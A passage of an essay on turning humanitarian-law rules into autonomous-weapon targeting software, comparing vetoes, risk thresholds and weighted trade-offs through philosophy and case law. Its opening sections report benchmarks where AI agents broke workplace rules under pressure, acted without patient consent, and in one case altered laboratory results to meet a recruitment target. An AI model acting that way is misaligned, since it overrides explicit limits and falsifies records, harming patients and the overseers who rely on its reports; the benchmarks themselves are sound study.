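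In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined newer models' recommendations in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with IHL in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, in 31.0 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. The graders were language models, including two of these three, although they used checklists written by experts in military law.

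In the same test, Li and colleagues stored Llama-3.2-3B's internal numbers with less precision, as engineers often do to run a model on small computers, and its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A written veto does not share this weakness, because rounding the numbers in a targeting program would not remove a line of code that blocks attacks on civilians.

Li and colleagues found that the models that most often mentioned the relevant legal constraint also complied most often. They infer that models violate rules mainly because they fail to recognise them, not because they recognise them and break them anyway. But better models could be better at both mentioning constraints and complying with them, and experiments with office work suggest the opposite of what Li and colleagues infer.

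*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tasks that they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule, for example by paying a claim that was on hold for a fraud review. The models broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user stated it in the instructions, and in 32.2 per cent when the same rule appeared only in an internal document. Telling the models to keep going until they had finished, and prompting them again whenever they stopped, raised these figures to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the rule had already appeared on the model's screen. In most of a smaller sample, the model had written the rule down before breaking it.

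*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that arrange medical care, found a similar pattern. Agents that had read the instructions on patient consent still acted without a required permission in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for agents that had not read them. The agents chose whether to read the instructions, so reading them may not explain the difference.

In these experiments, a written rule behaved much more like a cost than a veto. It reduced violations, but the size of the reduction varied with where the rule appeared and how strongly the prompt emphasized results. Nobody chose the size of that reduction, and it cannot be looked up as K can.

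Some models come much closer to treating rules as firm limits. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 scenarios where explicit rules conflict with performance targets. In one scenario, models had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25. Across all scenarios, Grok-4.20 broke the rules in 62.8 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of its 80.

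That result shows that training can make a model follow written rules under pressure. It doesn't show that the model treats the rules as hard limits, because a very large penalty for breaking them would produce the same results in all 80 runs. With only 40 scenarios, the data are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. An army that relied on a sentence in a prompt would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed the model, compressed it or reworded its orders. A separate filter that checks the target of each proposed attack would apply the same check after any of those changes, but it would still depend on the system that identifies the target.

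## Applying the ban on attacking civilians when the target's status is uncertain

A veto is the obvious way to encode the ban on attacking civilians, because neither depends on military advantage. Civilians lose their protection only through their own conduct, no matter how much an attacker would gain by killing them.

The principle of distinction also protects some enemy fighters. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an essay on the law of autonomous weapons, cites Article 41 of the Protocol, which covers fighters who have been captured, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. A veto based only on whether the target wears a uniform would not protect any of these fighters.

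A program that applies the veto never knows for certain who or what its target is. Its sensors and software give it a probability, so the designer has to decide how probable it must be that the target is a civilian before the veto removes the attack. The invented options have so far treated the identity of each target as certain. Suppose instead that the system makes these estimates:

| Option | Advantage score | Chance that the target is civilian |
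|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% |
| B | 9 | 4% |
| C | 3 | 0.1% |
| D | 14 | 99% |
| Hold fire | 0 | no target |

D's figure is 99 per cent rather than 100 because a program cannot completely rule out a disguised army unit, even when the people in view are plainly shoppers at a market.

### Any risk, certainty or a threshold

Philosophers face the same difficulty with moral rules that allow no exceptions, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to apply such a rule when nobody is sure whether an act would break it.

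The rule could apply whenever the probability that a target is civilian is above zero. The veto would then remove A, B, C and D and leave only holding fire. It would do the same for almost any list of options, because almost no target has exactly zero chance of being civilian. Huemer notes that a ban on promise-breaking, read this way, would forbid every action, since any action might break a promise the person has forgotten.

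At the other extreme, the rule could apply only when the probability reaches 100 per cent. The veto would then remove no options, not even D, and a system that maximised advantage would attack the market.

The third possibility is a threshold. At 5 per cent, the veto removes D, however great its advantage, and keeps A, B and C. The exact figure matters, because at 2 per cent the veto would also remove B, and the weighted sum with w = 2 would return C.

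Huemer objects that a threshold can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. It seems hard to deny that if each act is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. This principle does not apply if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, because cutting one wire is then right only if you leave the other alone. Attacks on two separate trucks do not interact in this way, yet a threshold can still allow each attack and forbid both.

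### One hundred attacks

The problem grows with the number of attacks. Suppose a force makes 100 attacks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian by mistake. The chance that all 100 avoid this error is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack on a civilian is about 63 per cent. A 5 per cent threshold would permit each attack individually, even though the risk across the whole series is far above 5 per cent.

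The designer could apply the 5 per cent threshold to the running total. Five attacks would be acceptable, with a combined risk of 4.9 per cent, but a sixth would raise it to 5.9 per cent. To stay under the threshold, the force would have to reduce the risk of each attack to about 1 in 2,000 for 100 attacks, or about 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 attacks. Huemer argues similarly that even if criminal courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the total risk of convicting an innocent person would almost certainly exceed the threshold over millions of trials.

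Using a running total also requires deciding whose attacks it counts. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at 95 per cent certainty, while another needs 99 per cent because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Similarly, if each drone had its own total, one that had fired five times would have to spare a truck that an identical but unused drone could attack. If the total covered the whole force instead, one unit's attacks would use up another's allowance.

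The 63 per cent figure also depends on the errors being independent, and errors in software often have a common cause. Suppose all 100 attacks rely on one program, which has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it mistake every farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. Suppose also that all 100 targets are farm vehicles if the fault occurs. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then only 1 per cent, so the series passes the threshold, but if the fault occurs, all 100 attacks hit civilians. The average number of mistakes is one whether the errors are independent or share this cause. A limit on the chance of any mistake therefore favours the arrangement with the much worse possible outcome.

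### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made the puzzle well known among philosophers in 2006 with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing anyone who poses a threat innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

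If the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the theory implies that you should shoot each skier. It also implies that you should not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 per cent. Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet, and it would be strange if the theory forbade this but allowed you to kill them with two.

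They conclude that absolute moral rules cannot guide people who are uncertain. Several philosophers have replied, and each reply implies a different rule for weapon designers.

### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that such a ban protects individuals, each of whom can object only to the risk that he or she faces. Each skier faces a 4 per cent risk of wrongful death and nobody faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so you may shoot both. By the same reasoning, 100 attacks on 100 different trucks would be acceptable if each attack was acceptable on its own.

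Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that risks can also accumulate for one person. A doctor might give a patient three drugs whose chances of harm are each acceptable but together exceed the threshold. The reply must also assume that groups have no rights of their own, and that the duty is owed to particular people rather than to whoever turns out to be the victim.

Huemer's wartime example is more damaging to the test. The threshold is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war in one of three ways. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, or bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all civilians. The third option is to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The test forbids shooting the brother,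 because his personal risk is above 10 per cent. It allows the soldier to destroy a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk. Judging risk person by person removes the conflict between one attack and many, but it ignores how many people will die. A designer who used this test for a weapon would need a separate rule against attacks that are certain to kill civilians who cannot yet be identified.

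### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney defends the threshold using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing the dominated option is therefore hard to justify.

Applied to a weapon, the argument needs a ranking of four results. The worst is attacking a civilian. Above it come holding fire against a lawful target, then hitting a lawful target, and best of all is sparing a civilian as the ban requires. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the target is civilian:

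| Chance of a result at least as good as | Hold fire | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a civilian | 100% | 100% |
| Holding fire against a lawful target | 100% | 50% |
| Hitting a lawful target | 50% | 50% |
| Sparing a civilian | 50% | 0% |

Holding fire is at least as good in every row and better in two, so it dominates. If the chance that the target is civilian drops to 49 per cent, attacking is better in the third row, by 51 to 49, and holding fire no longer dominates. The threshold of 50 per cent follows from the ranking, so nobody has to pick it. But this only works if the ranking places sparing a civilian above any military success. If holding fire had the same modest value whoever the target was, the argument would forbid an attack only if the target were certain to be a civilian.

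A rule that lets a weapon fire despite a 49 per cent chance of killing a civilian gives civilians very little protection. Tarsney concedes that this threshold seems too lax for serious decisions, such as whether a judge should punish someone who may be innocent, and presents it as a minimum standard that other principles could tighten.

Tarsney responds to the skier case by applying the theory to single choices, not separately to sets of them. You may shoot each skier, so you may shoot both, even with one bullet, because you are still deciding about two people. But if the only shot available is one bullet for both, you face a single choice with the combined risk. You may then have to let all twenty people die, although you would have been allowed to fire if you could also have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the theory.

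Applying a risk threshold to each choice can forbid a commander from using an autonomous weapon for attacks that would be allowed if approved one at a time. A commander who approves 100 attacks separately makes 100 choices, each with a 1 per cent risk of hitting civilians. A commander who switches on a weapon that will find and attack 100 trucks, with no way to exclude any of them, makes one choice with a 63 per cent risk. Even Tarsney's lax threshold allows the separate attacks but forbids switching on the weapon, although the same trucks are hit in both cases. The ICRC also says that the user must ensure, when activating the weapon, that every later strike will be lawful.

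Tarsney shows how much depends on this distinction between one choice and many. In the first of a series of cases, someone runs a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. If a thousand people each do the same, it is about 99.996 per cent certain that at least one innocent person will die. In the next cases, one person takes all thousand risks, first separately, then at the same moment, then with a single button. In the last, exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and their names are known. If each step is acceptable, it is acceptable to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute ban forbids. Tarsney thinks a defender of the ban does best to stop where a thousand choices become one, but admits that stopping there is uncomfortable.

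### Changing how the values combine

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees with the critics that a fixed risk threshold fails. Whether it permits the same conduct can depend on whether that conduct is described as one act or several. It also treats all options above the threshold alike, so an act with a 20 per cent risk is as forbidden as one with a 90 per cent risk, even when those are the only two options. Lee-Stronach proves that other absolute theories avoid both faults, and gives two examples of such theories.

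One option is a ranking that first minimises expected wrongdoing and considers other goods only to break ties. Like the harm-first ranking of attacks, it handles forced choices well but ranks holding fire first whenever that is possible, so a weapon would almost never fire. Lee-Stronach accepts that under this rule the slightest chance of doing right outweighs any amount of good. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) argues that lexical models of caution permit circular choices, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

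Lee-Stronach's other rule keeps ordinary expected values but caps how much lesser goods can count, as in the earlier example of the shrinking headaches. Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach used orthodox expected utility theory to defend absolute priorities in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). If attacking a civilian counts as a loss of 100 units and military advantage can never count for as much as 100, no advantage justifies an attack on a known civilian. But a 4 per cent risk of attacking a civilian counts as an expected loss of only 4, and an advantage that counts for 50 would justify attacking a target with a 49 per cent chance of being civilian. The ban is therefore absolute only when the target is known to be a civilian. Below certainty, a larger advantage justifies a larger risk.

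### Ignoring negligible risks

Another approach, from *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017), keeps the strict ranking but ignores very unlikely outcomes. Martin Smith develops it by recording deaths and lesser harms as separate numbers, ranking options by expected deaths first, and allowing people to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a level treated as negligible. On this view, you may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache medicine despite the remote chance of a fatal crash.

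Smith points out that the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Imagine ten million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, and suppose that any chance below 1 in 5 million counts as negligible. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so a person who lists the ten pills separately may ignore each of them, and therefore the poison altogether. A weapon's software could ignore a 1 per cent risk of hitting a civilian in the same way, by listing farmers, drivers, shepherds and others as separate outcomes until the risk of each fell below the limit.

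Smith therefore judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive would need one, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill at random would need none, however many harmless pills surround it, so nobody may ignore that risk. A commander could likewise disregard the chance that a saboteur had tampered with a drone's camera, but not the drone's known tendency to mistake brooms for rifles. Even if that tendency caused only one error in a million attacks, the error would be normal for that drone, so under the strict ranking the drone could never fire at people. Smith admits that a fairly probable outcome might count as abnormal, and so as negligible, and leaves that problem for later work.

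### Whether a mistake breaks the ban

Defining the ban by the attacker's aim does not remove the need to judge probabilities. The Protocol says that civilians may not be "the object of attack", so a designer might argue that the ban concerns what the attacker is trying to do, which the attacker knows, and that a mistaken attack is therefore not always a breach. Huemer replies with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government into surrender. The pilot says that killing civilians was never part of the plan, since it would have worked equally well if every resident had been a soldier. The excuse fails because the pilot meant to kill those people and had good reason to believe they were civilians, and how good that reason has to be is again a question of probability.

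*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a narrower argument, using the example of an enemy command centre that holds mostly soldiers and five to ten civilians. An attack on it would be proportionate even if it killed up to twenty civilians. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The essay argues that using the drone does not breach distinction, even though the commander expects these errors, because the commander directs the attack at the command centre and the drone is no more an agent than an artillery shell. On this view, the civilian deaths are incidental harm, and the duty of precaution requires the commander to use the drone instead of the bomb because it would kill fewer civilians.

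The argument is persuasive for that building. The civilians are inside a lawful target, and a weapon that spares some of them cannot be worse in law than one that spares none. The argument is weaker for a drone searching a residential street for gunmen, because the street is not a military objective and each decision to fire is about one person. According to the essay itself, where fighters wear no uniform, distinction often requires holding fire until someone commits a hostile act.

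The classification also changes which rule applies to errors. If mistakes count as incidental harm, they belong in the weighted sum. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that B's target is a civilian bus with 40 people aboard. That adds 1.6 expected deaths and, with w = 2, lowers B's score from 5 to 1.8, below C's 2.6. A veto with a 5 per cent threshold would leave B's score at 5.

### How much doubt the law allows

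Under the Protocol, persons (Article 50(1)) and objects (Article 52(3)) are presumed civilian in case of doubt, but neither article specifies how much doubt is required. If any doubt were enough, the presumption would work like Huemer's first option and forbid nearly every attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

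The United States used to reject the presumption. Lawfare quotes the 2016 version of the Department of Defense's law of war manual, which stated that customary law contained "no legal presumption of civilian status". The manual's reason, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, was that a presumption might encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians and so put more civilians in danger. In July 2023 the department adopted its present duty to presume protection. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023).

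The new wording makes civilian status the default but sets no numerical threshold for overcoming that presumption. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, an essay on the practical side of the change, a former military legal adviser complains that some doubt almost always exists in targeting. Lawyers now have to tell commanders to apply the presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that a cautious targeting program would apply a stricter standard, waiting for conclusive evidence before treating an apparent civilian as a participant in the fighting.

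The standard also depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. The same essay compares soldiers clearing a trench, who can hear a wounded enemy screaming, with a pilot overhead who cannot. Legally, the soldiers should recognise that the man is out of the fight, but the pilot may not have to. A better camera on an autonomous weapon can therefore raise the legal standard the weapon must meet, as well as its accuracy.

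### Certainty thresholds in a weapon

A person can judge whether a target's status is in doubt without using a number, but a program needs a numerical threshold. Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack unless the robot has identified the target with a preset level of certainty, however great the military necessity of attacking it. Designers could set a separate level for each kind of target, since a tank is easier to recognise than a man with a rifle.

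Such a threshold protects civilians only if the designer interprets the certainty figure correctly. Suppose a program correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. In a town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it will flag about 19 fighters and 10 civilians, so roughly a third of the people it flags are civilians. At a base with 980 fighters and 20 civilians, the same program would flag about 931 fighters and, on average, 0.2 civilians. An engineer who tested it at the base would find that almost everyone it flagged was a fighter. The preset threshold therefore has to apply to the chance that a particular person in a particular place is a civilian, which requires an estimate of how many civilians are present.

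### Whether a threshold brings back a trade-off

Lowering the certainty that a weapon needs will let it hit more lawful targets and more civilians. Suppose it detects 100 vehicles. It gives 60 of them a 0.5 per cent chance of being civilian, 25 a 4 per cent chance, 10 a 20 per cent chance and 5 a 60 per cent chance. If those estimates are accurate, the average results are:

| Highest chance of being civilian that the rule accepts | Vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles missed |
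|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.3 | 34 |
| 5% | 85 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 95 | 3.3 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 per cent means attacking one more civilian vehicle and 24 more military ones. Raising it from 5 to 25 per cent means attacking two more civilian vehicles and only eight more military ones. An army that settles on 5 per cent has accepted the first exchange but not the second. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a trade-off, even if nobody calculates it.

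Using a fixed threshold still differs from trading lives for advantage in the weighted sum. A headquarters worth 100 points needs the same certainty as a truck worth one, and no number of points permits an attack on someone the system has identified as a civilian. Better information can also reduce the trade-off. If another hour of watching showed which one of the 25 doubtful vehicles was civilian, the weapon could spare it and attack the other 24. More watching would not save the six people expected to die in option A if they live beside the target and the attack goes ahead. The value of better information when a target's status is uncertain is a strong reason to treat the duty to verify as part of the rule, and to let the system delay an attack as well as approve or reject it.

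The difference disappears if the required certainty falls as the target becomes more valuable. Huemer recommends a rule with this effect. It gives breaking the ban a large but finite weight, W, and counts a risk p of breaking it as p × W. This is the penalty K from the previous section, multiplied by a probability. If the system subtracts it from the weighted sum with w = 2, it chooses B for any W between about 3.2 and 61.5. But if analysts gave D 1,000 points, W would have to exceed about 1,002 to exclude D. At that weight, B's 4 per cent risk would take 40 points off its score, and the system would choose C.

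Huemer sees no evidence for an absolute rule over a strong one. He may be right about morality, but a designer encoding the Protocol has evidence in its text, which bans attacks on civilians in all circumstances. The designer can still use Huemer's weight below a fixed threshold. With a 5 per cent threshold, the veto removes D whatever its score, and W can be low enough to keep B while still making the system prefer the more certain of two otherwise equal targets.

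## Which form of rule fits the word "excessive"

After a veto rules out attacks on civilians, the remaining attacks must still satisfy the rule of proportionality, which prohibits "excessive" incidental harm. Lawyers read that word in different ways. Some, like Winter, ask whether the advantage outweighs the harm. Others ask whether there is too much harm per unit of advantage. On the strictest reading, some harm is also too great whatever the advantage.

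### One sum, used as a limit or as a score

Suppose an army sets a ratio threshold of 0.25 expected deaths per point of advantage. Multiplying both sides of that test by the advantage, and then by 4, gives

4 × expected deaths ≤ advantage

An attack therefore passes if advantage − 4 × expected deaths is not negative. This test compares the weighted sum, with w = 4, to zero. An army that counts each death as four points of harm and requires the advantage to at least equal the harm applies the same test. In general, a ratio threshold of r corresponds to a weight of 1 ÷ r.

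| Option | Deaths per point of advantage | Advantage − 4 × deaths | Passes the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −14 | no |
| B | 0.22 | 1 | yes |
| C | 0.07 | 2.2 | yes |
| Hold fire | none | 0 | yes |

As a limit, the sum rules out A and allows B and C, so a commander who wants the most advantage may choose B. A program that maximises the same sum chooses C, which has six points less advantage than B but 1.8 fewer expected deaths. Two armies could agree that a death counts for four points and still attack different targets. At w = 2 both procedures lead to B, so a trial at that weight would not show which one a program used.

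Option D, the attack on civilians, also passes, with three deaths for 14 points, or 0.21 deaths per point. But this calculation makes sense only after the target has been found lawful. Sari writes in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that one does not get to proportionality unless the principle of distinction is observed first.

### Why the treaty sets a limit

If proportionality were a goal, the law would require whichever option had the highest sum. B would be unlawful because C scores higher. Holding fire would also be unlawful, since it scores 0 and C scores 2.2, yet the law of targeting never requires an attack. Even if the goal applied only to commanders who had decided to attack, a commander would break the law by destroying B's target when a strike on C's target, perhaps in another valley and for another purpose, had a higher sum.

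The wording of the Protocol also supports a limit. Article 51(5), which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, lists disproportionate attacks among the prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Its test compares the harm expected from an attack with the advantage anticipated from that same attack, without reference to alternatives. Article 57 requires planners to refrain from, cancel or suspend an attack that fails this test. Planners must compare options under separate duties, which govern the choice of weapons and methods and the choice between similar objectives. Those duties would add little if proportionality already required planners to choose the option with the best total.

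Sari's account of the negotiations in the 1970s supports the same conclusion. Several states, including Romania and Iraq, opposed any rule of proportionality because they thought it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Canada answered that a total ban on incidental harm would create a very difficult situation, and other states noted that military objectives and civilians are often closely mixed. The ICRC's representative said that the ideal was to eliminate civilian losses, but proposed "a limited rule the advantage of which was that it could be observed". The states agreed to the rule once they had tied it to the precautions in Article 57.

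Sari calls the result "an absolute ceiling" on incidental harm. It is absolute in that no lawful attack may exceed it, but it rises with the advantage. At a ratio threshold of 0.25, the limit is one expected civilian death for an attack worth 4 points and ten for an attack worth 40.

The best argument for a goal comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The judges wrote, in a passage that Gisel quotes, that the "basic obligation to spare civilians and civilian objects as much as possible" must guide an attacker who considers proportionality. That obligation is a goal, and the judges made it part of the proportionality assessment.

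This argument has some support from a dictionary definition of "excessive" as "greater than what is normal or necessary", which van den Boogaard (2019) quotes in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*. If harm is excessive whenever it is greater than necessary, then A's six expected deaths are excessive because B offers nearly the same advantage with two, and A can be rejected without a ratio threshold.

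But the Protocol prohibits harm that is excessive in relation to the advantage, not harm that is greater than necessary. The judges in Galić also described what should guide the attacker, and did not hold that every avoidable death makes an attack disproportionate. Their statement is better evidence that the limit and the duty to minimise harm apply together. An army that treats the ratio threshold as an allowance to use up would stay within the limit but breach the duty to minimise harm.

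The opposite mistake is to think that minimising harm is enough. Gisel reports that US forces assess proportionality after taking all feasible precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some of the experts who met in Quebec saw a risk that the American sequence might lead a commander to judge an attack proportionate merely because nothing more could be done to reduce the harm. If A could not be carried out with less harm, it would satisfy the duty of precaution and still cause 0.6 deaths per point.

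Precautions can make the ratio worse. The experts mentioned that a strike at night may spare civilians but find fewer fighters at the target. Suppose a precaution reduces B's expected deaths from 2 to 1.5 and its advantage from 9 points to 5. The ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.3, so a limit between those values would forbid the gentler attack and allow the more harmful one. This is a problem for the view that the ratio captures everything that matters. It is also a reason to check proportionality again at the end, as all the Quebec experts agreed an attacker must.

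### Harm that no advantage could justify

A ratio threshold alone sets no upper bound on harm. A threshold of 0.25 would allow an attack worth 2,400 points that was expected to kill 600 people. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol rejects this result, holding that incidental losses should never be extensive. A programmer who accepted that view would add a fixed maximum for expected deaths and require an attack to stay within both limits.

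Other lawyers reply that extensive harm need not be excessive, because "extensive" describes an amount, while the treaty's "excessive in relation to" describes a relationship between two amounts. In 2010 the German Federal Prosecutor General applied the relative reading to an air strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan. According to Gisel, the prosecutor said the attack would not have been out of proportion even if dozens of civilian casualties were anticipated, given the value of destroying the tankers and killing high-level Taliban.

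Judges have also asked for both sides of the comparison. In the Prlić case, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal found that heavy shelling of East Mostar had caused excessive harm. In 2017 the appeals chamber held that the trial judges had erred by reaching this conclusion without determining the military advantage. If extensive harm were unlawful by itself, they would not have needed to. (The finding of an unlawful attack on civilians survived, largely because the shelling was indiscriminate.)

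Earlier rules had combined the two approaches. Sari quotes the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, which never became a treaty. They imposed a veto away from the fighting on land, where an aircraft had to abstain from bombing if it could not hit its target without indiscriminately bombing civilians. They required a comparison near the fighting, where an aircraft could bomb a town if the military presence there was important enough, "having regard to the danger" to civilians. The states that negotiated the 1977 Protocol knew both forms and wrote the proportionality rule as a comparison.

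Luigi Daniele, whose 2024 article Sari sets out to refute, has defended a stricter limit on other grounds. He argues that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack that is almost certain to hit at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives would then be indiscriminate, and so unlawful whatever its military advantage. If A and B each have a single military objective and their expected deaths are close to certain, both would be unlawful, leaving only C and holding fire.

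Sari replies that "incidental" describes an undesired consequence of an attack directed at a military objective, whatever its relative size. A 1907 convention on naval bombardment rested on a similar idea. It freed commanders from responsibility for "unavoidable" damage when they shelled military targets in a port, and its French text called such damage *involontaire*, although anyone firing naval guns at a harbour could foresee it. Sari's reading fits the Protocol better, because "excessive" would add much less to the rule if "incidental" already kept civilian harm below the number of targets.

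Both arguments make the relationship between harm and advantage more complicated than a fixed ratio. Van den Boogaard argues that the line between lawful and excessive harm is not straight. At its low end, a marginal advantage is unlikely to count as "concrete and direct", so the attacker should call off the attack even if the expected harm is also marginal. An attack worth 0.2 points with 0.04 expected deaths has a ratio of 0.2 and passes the threshold, but van den Boogaard would reject it. A programmer could handle such cases by requiring a minimum advantage.

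Article 51 separately prohibits weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and bombardment that treats several distinct targets in a city as a single target. The second ban responds to the area bombing of the Second World War. Both bans restrict methods of attack and set no maximum number of deaths, but they would stop many of the attacks that most worried the ICRC.

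Harm can also become extensive through repetition. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor disagreed, saying that an accumulation of lawful attacks is not by itself a crime. A hundred attacks like B would each be permitted under the threshold of 0.25, but together they would be expected to kill 200 people. A program that checks each attack separately follows the committee's view, and would need to keep a running total across attacks to follow the tribunal's.

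The case for reading the Protocol as setting a fixed ceiling is therefore weak, though an army may still adopt one as policy, because the law permits it to refuse lawful attacks. An army that uses a ratio threshold may also have a ceiling without knowing it, because the top of the advantage scale limits how much harm any attack can justify. If analysts score advantage from 0 to 10, a threshold of 0.25 expected deaths per point rules out every attack with more than 2.5 expected deaths.

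### "Clearly excessive" harm and doubtful cases

The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Protocol's rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall". The Quebec experts agreed that "clearly" matters only for criminal law. Van den Boogaard likewise rejects any claim that an attack is disproportionate only when the imbalance is clear.

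The two treaties therefore require two thresholds. If harm becomes excessive at 0.25 deaths per point and clearly excessive at 0.75, A's ratio of 0.6 falls between the two. Launching A would break the Protocol but would not meet the statute's definition of the crime. A designer who took the threshold from criminal judgments would build a weapon that regularly broke the law of targeting without exposing its users to prosecution.

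Even without "clearly", the word "excessive" may allow some imbalance. Van den Boogaard observes that, in the ordinary sense of the word, harm that exactly balances the advantage is not excessive, and harm slightly above that point may not be either, because "excessive" suggests something extreme. If one death did balance four points, the legal threshold could lie somewhat above 0.25. Van den Boogaard resists this conclusion and wants the law to give civilian harm more weight. The word's history does not strongly support either side. One of the Quebec experts reported that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested "excessive" when states were looking for an alternative to "proportionate", and that they kept it without much discussion.

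Lawyers also disagree about who should get the benefit of the doubt. Yoram Dinstein writes that "excessive" means "that disproportionality is not in doubt", a test that van den Boogaard considers too close to the criminal standard. Zając (2023) contrasts Dinstein with the philosopher Adil Haque, who argues that, ethically, combatants should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. The ICRC's 1987 commentary similarly states that civilians' interests should prevail where there is reason for hesitation.

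The difference can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose reasonable people put the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7 deaths per point. A and B fall within that range, so both are doubtful. Dinstein's wording would allow both, while Haque's would rule them out and leave C.

The Galić judgment's test for such cases is whether a fairly well-informed person in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing had earlier proposed a similar standard, the "reasonable military commander". It accepted that commanders with different training and experience might differ in close cases, but thought many would agree when harm was clearly disproportionate.

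The test worked best for judging what the attacker should have foreseen. In one incident in Galić, attackers shelled a crowd of about 200 people, made up of civilians and an unknown number of unarmed, off-duty soldiers. The judges held that an attacker would expect clearly excessive harm. The judges in the later trial of Radovan Karadžić called the same incident indiscriminate fire, so the two chambers condemned it under different rules.

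For a programmer, the test settles which information the forecast of deaths has to use, but not how many deaths a point of advantage can justify, because the test still contains the word "excessive". One of the Quebec experts drew a related comparison between commanders and judges, who have to act reasonably but also have to apply definitions and criteria. If reasonableness were the only criterion for commanders, the expert argued, the law would hardly provide a standard.

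### Whether experts share an exchange rate

A ratio threshold would be easier to defend if informed people agreed on it, but the academics and officers whom Statman and colleagues tested did not. The experiment also measured two other aspects of reliability, resistance to bias and responsiveness to relevant factors. The academics and officers did well on these, and the lay participants did not. Statman and colleagues conclude that the lack of agreement casts doubt on whether the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to comply with it.

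People can respond to the same facts in the same direction and still disagree about almost every attack. Imagine three experts whose ratio thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

| Attack | Deaths per point | Expert with 0.1 | Expert with 0.3 | Expert with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | refuses | refuses | approves |
| B | 0.22 | refuses | approves | approves |
| C | 0.07 | approves | approves | approves |

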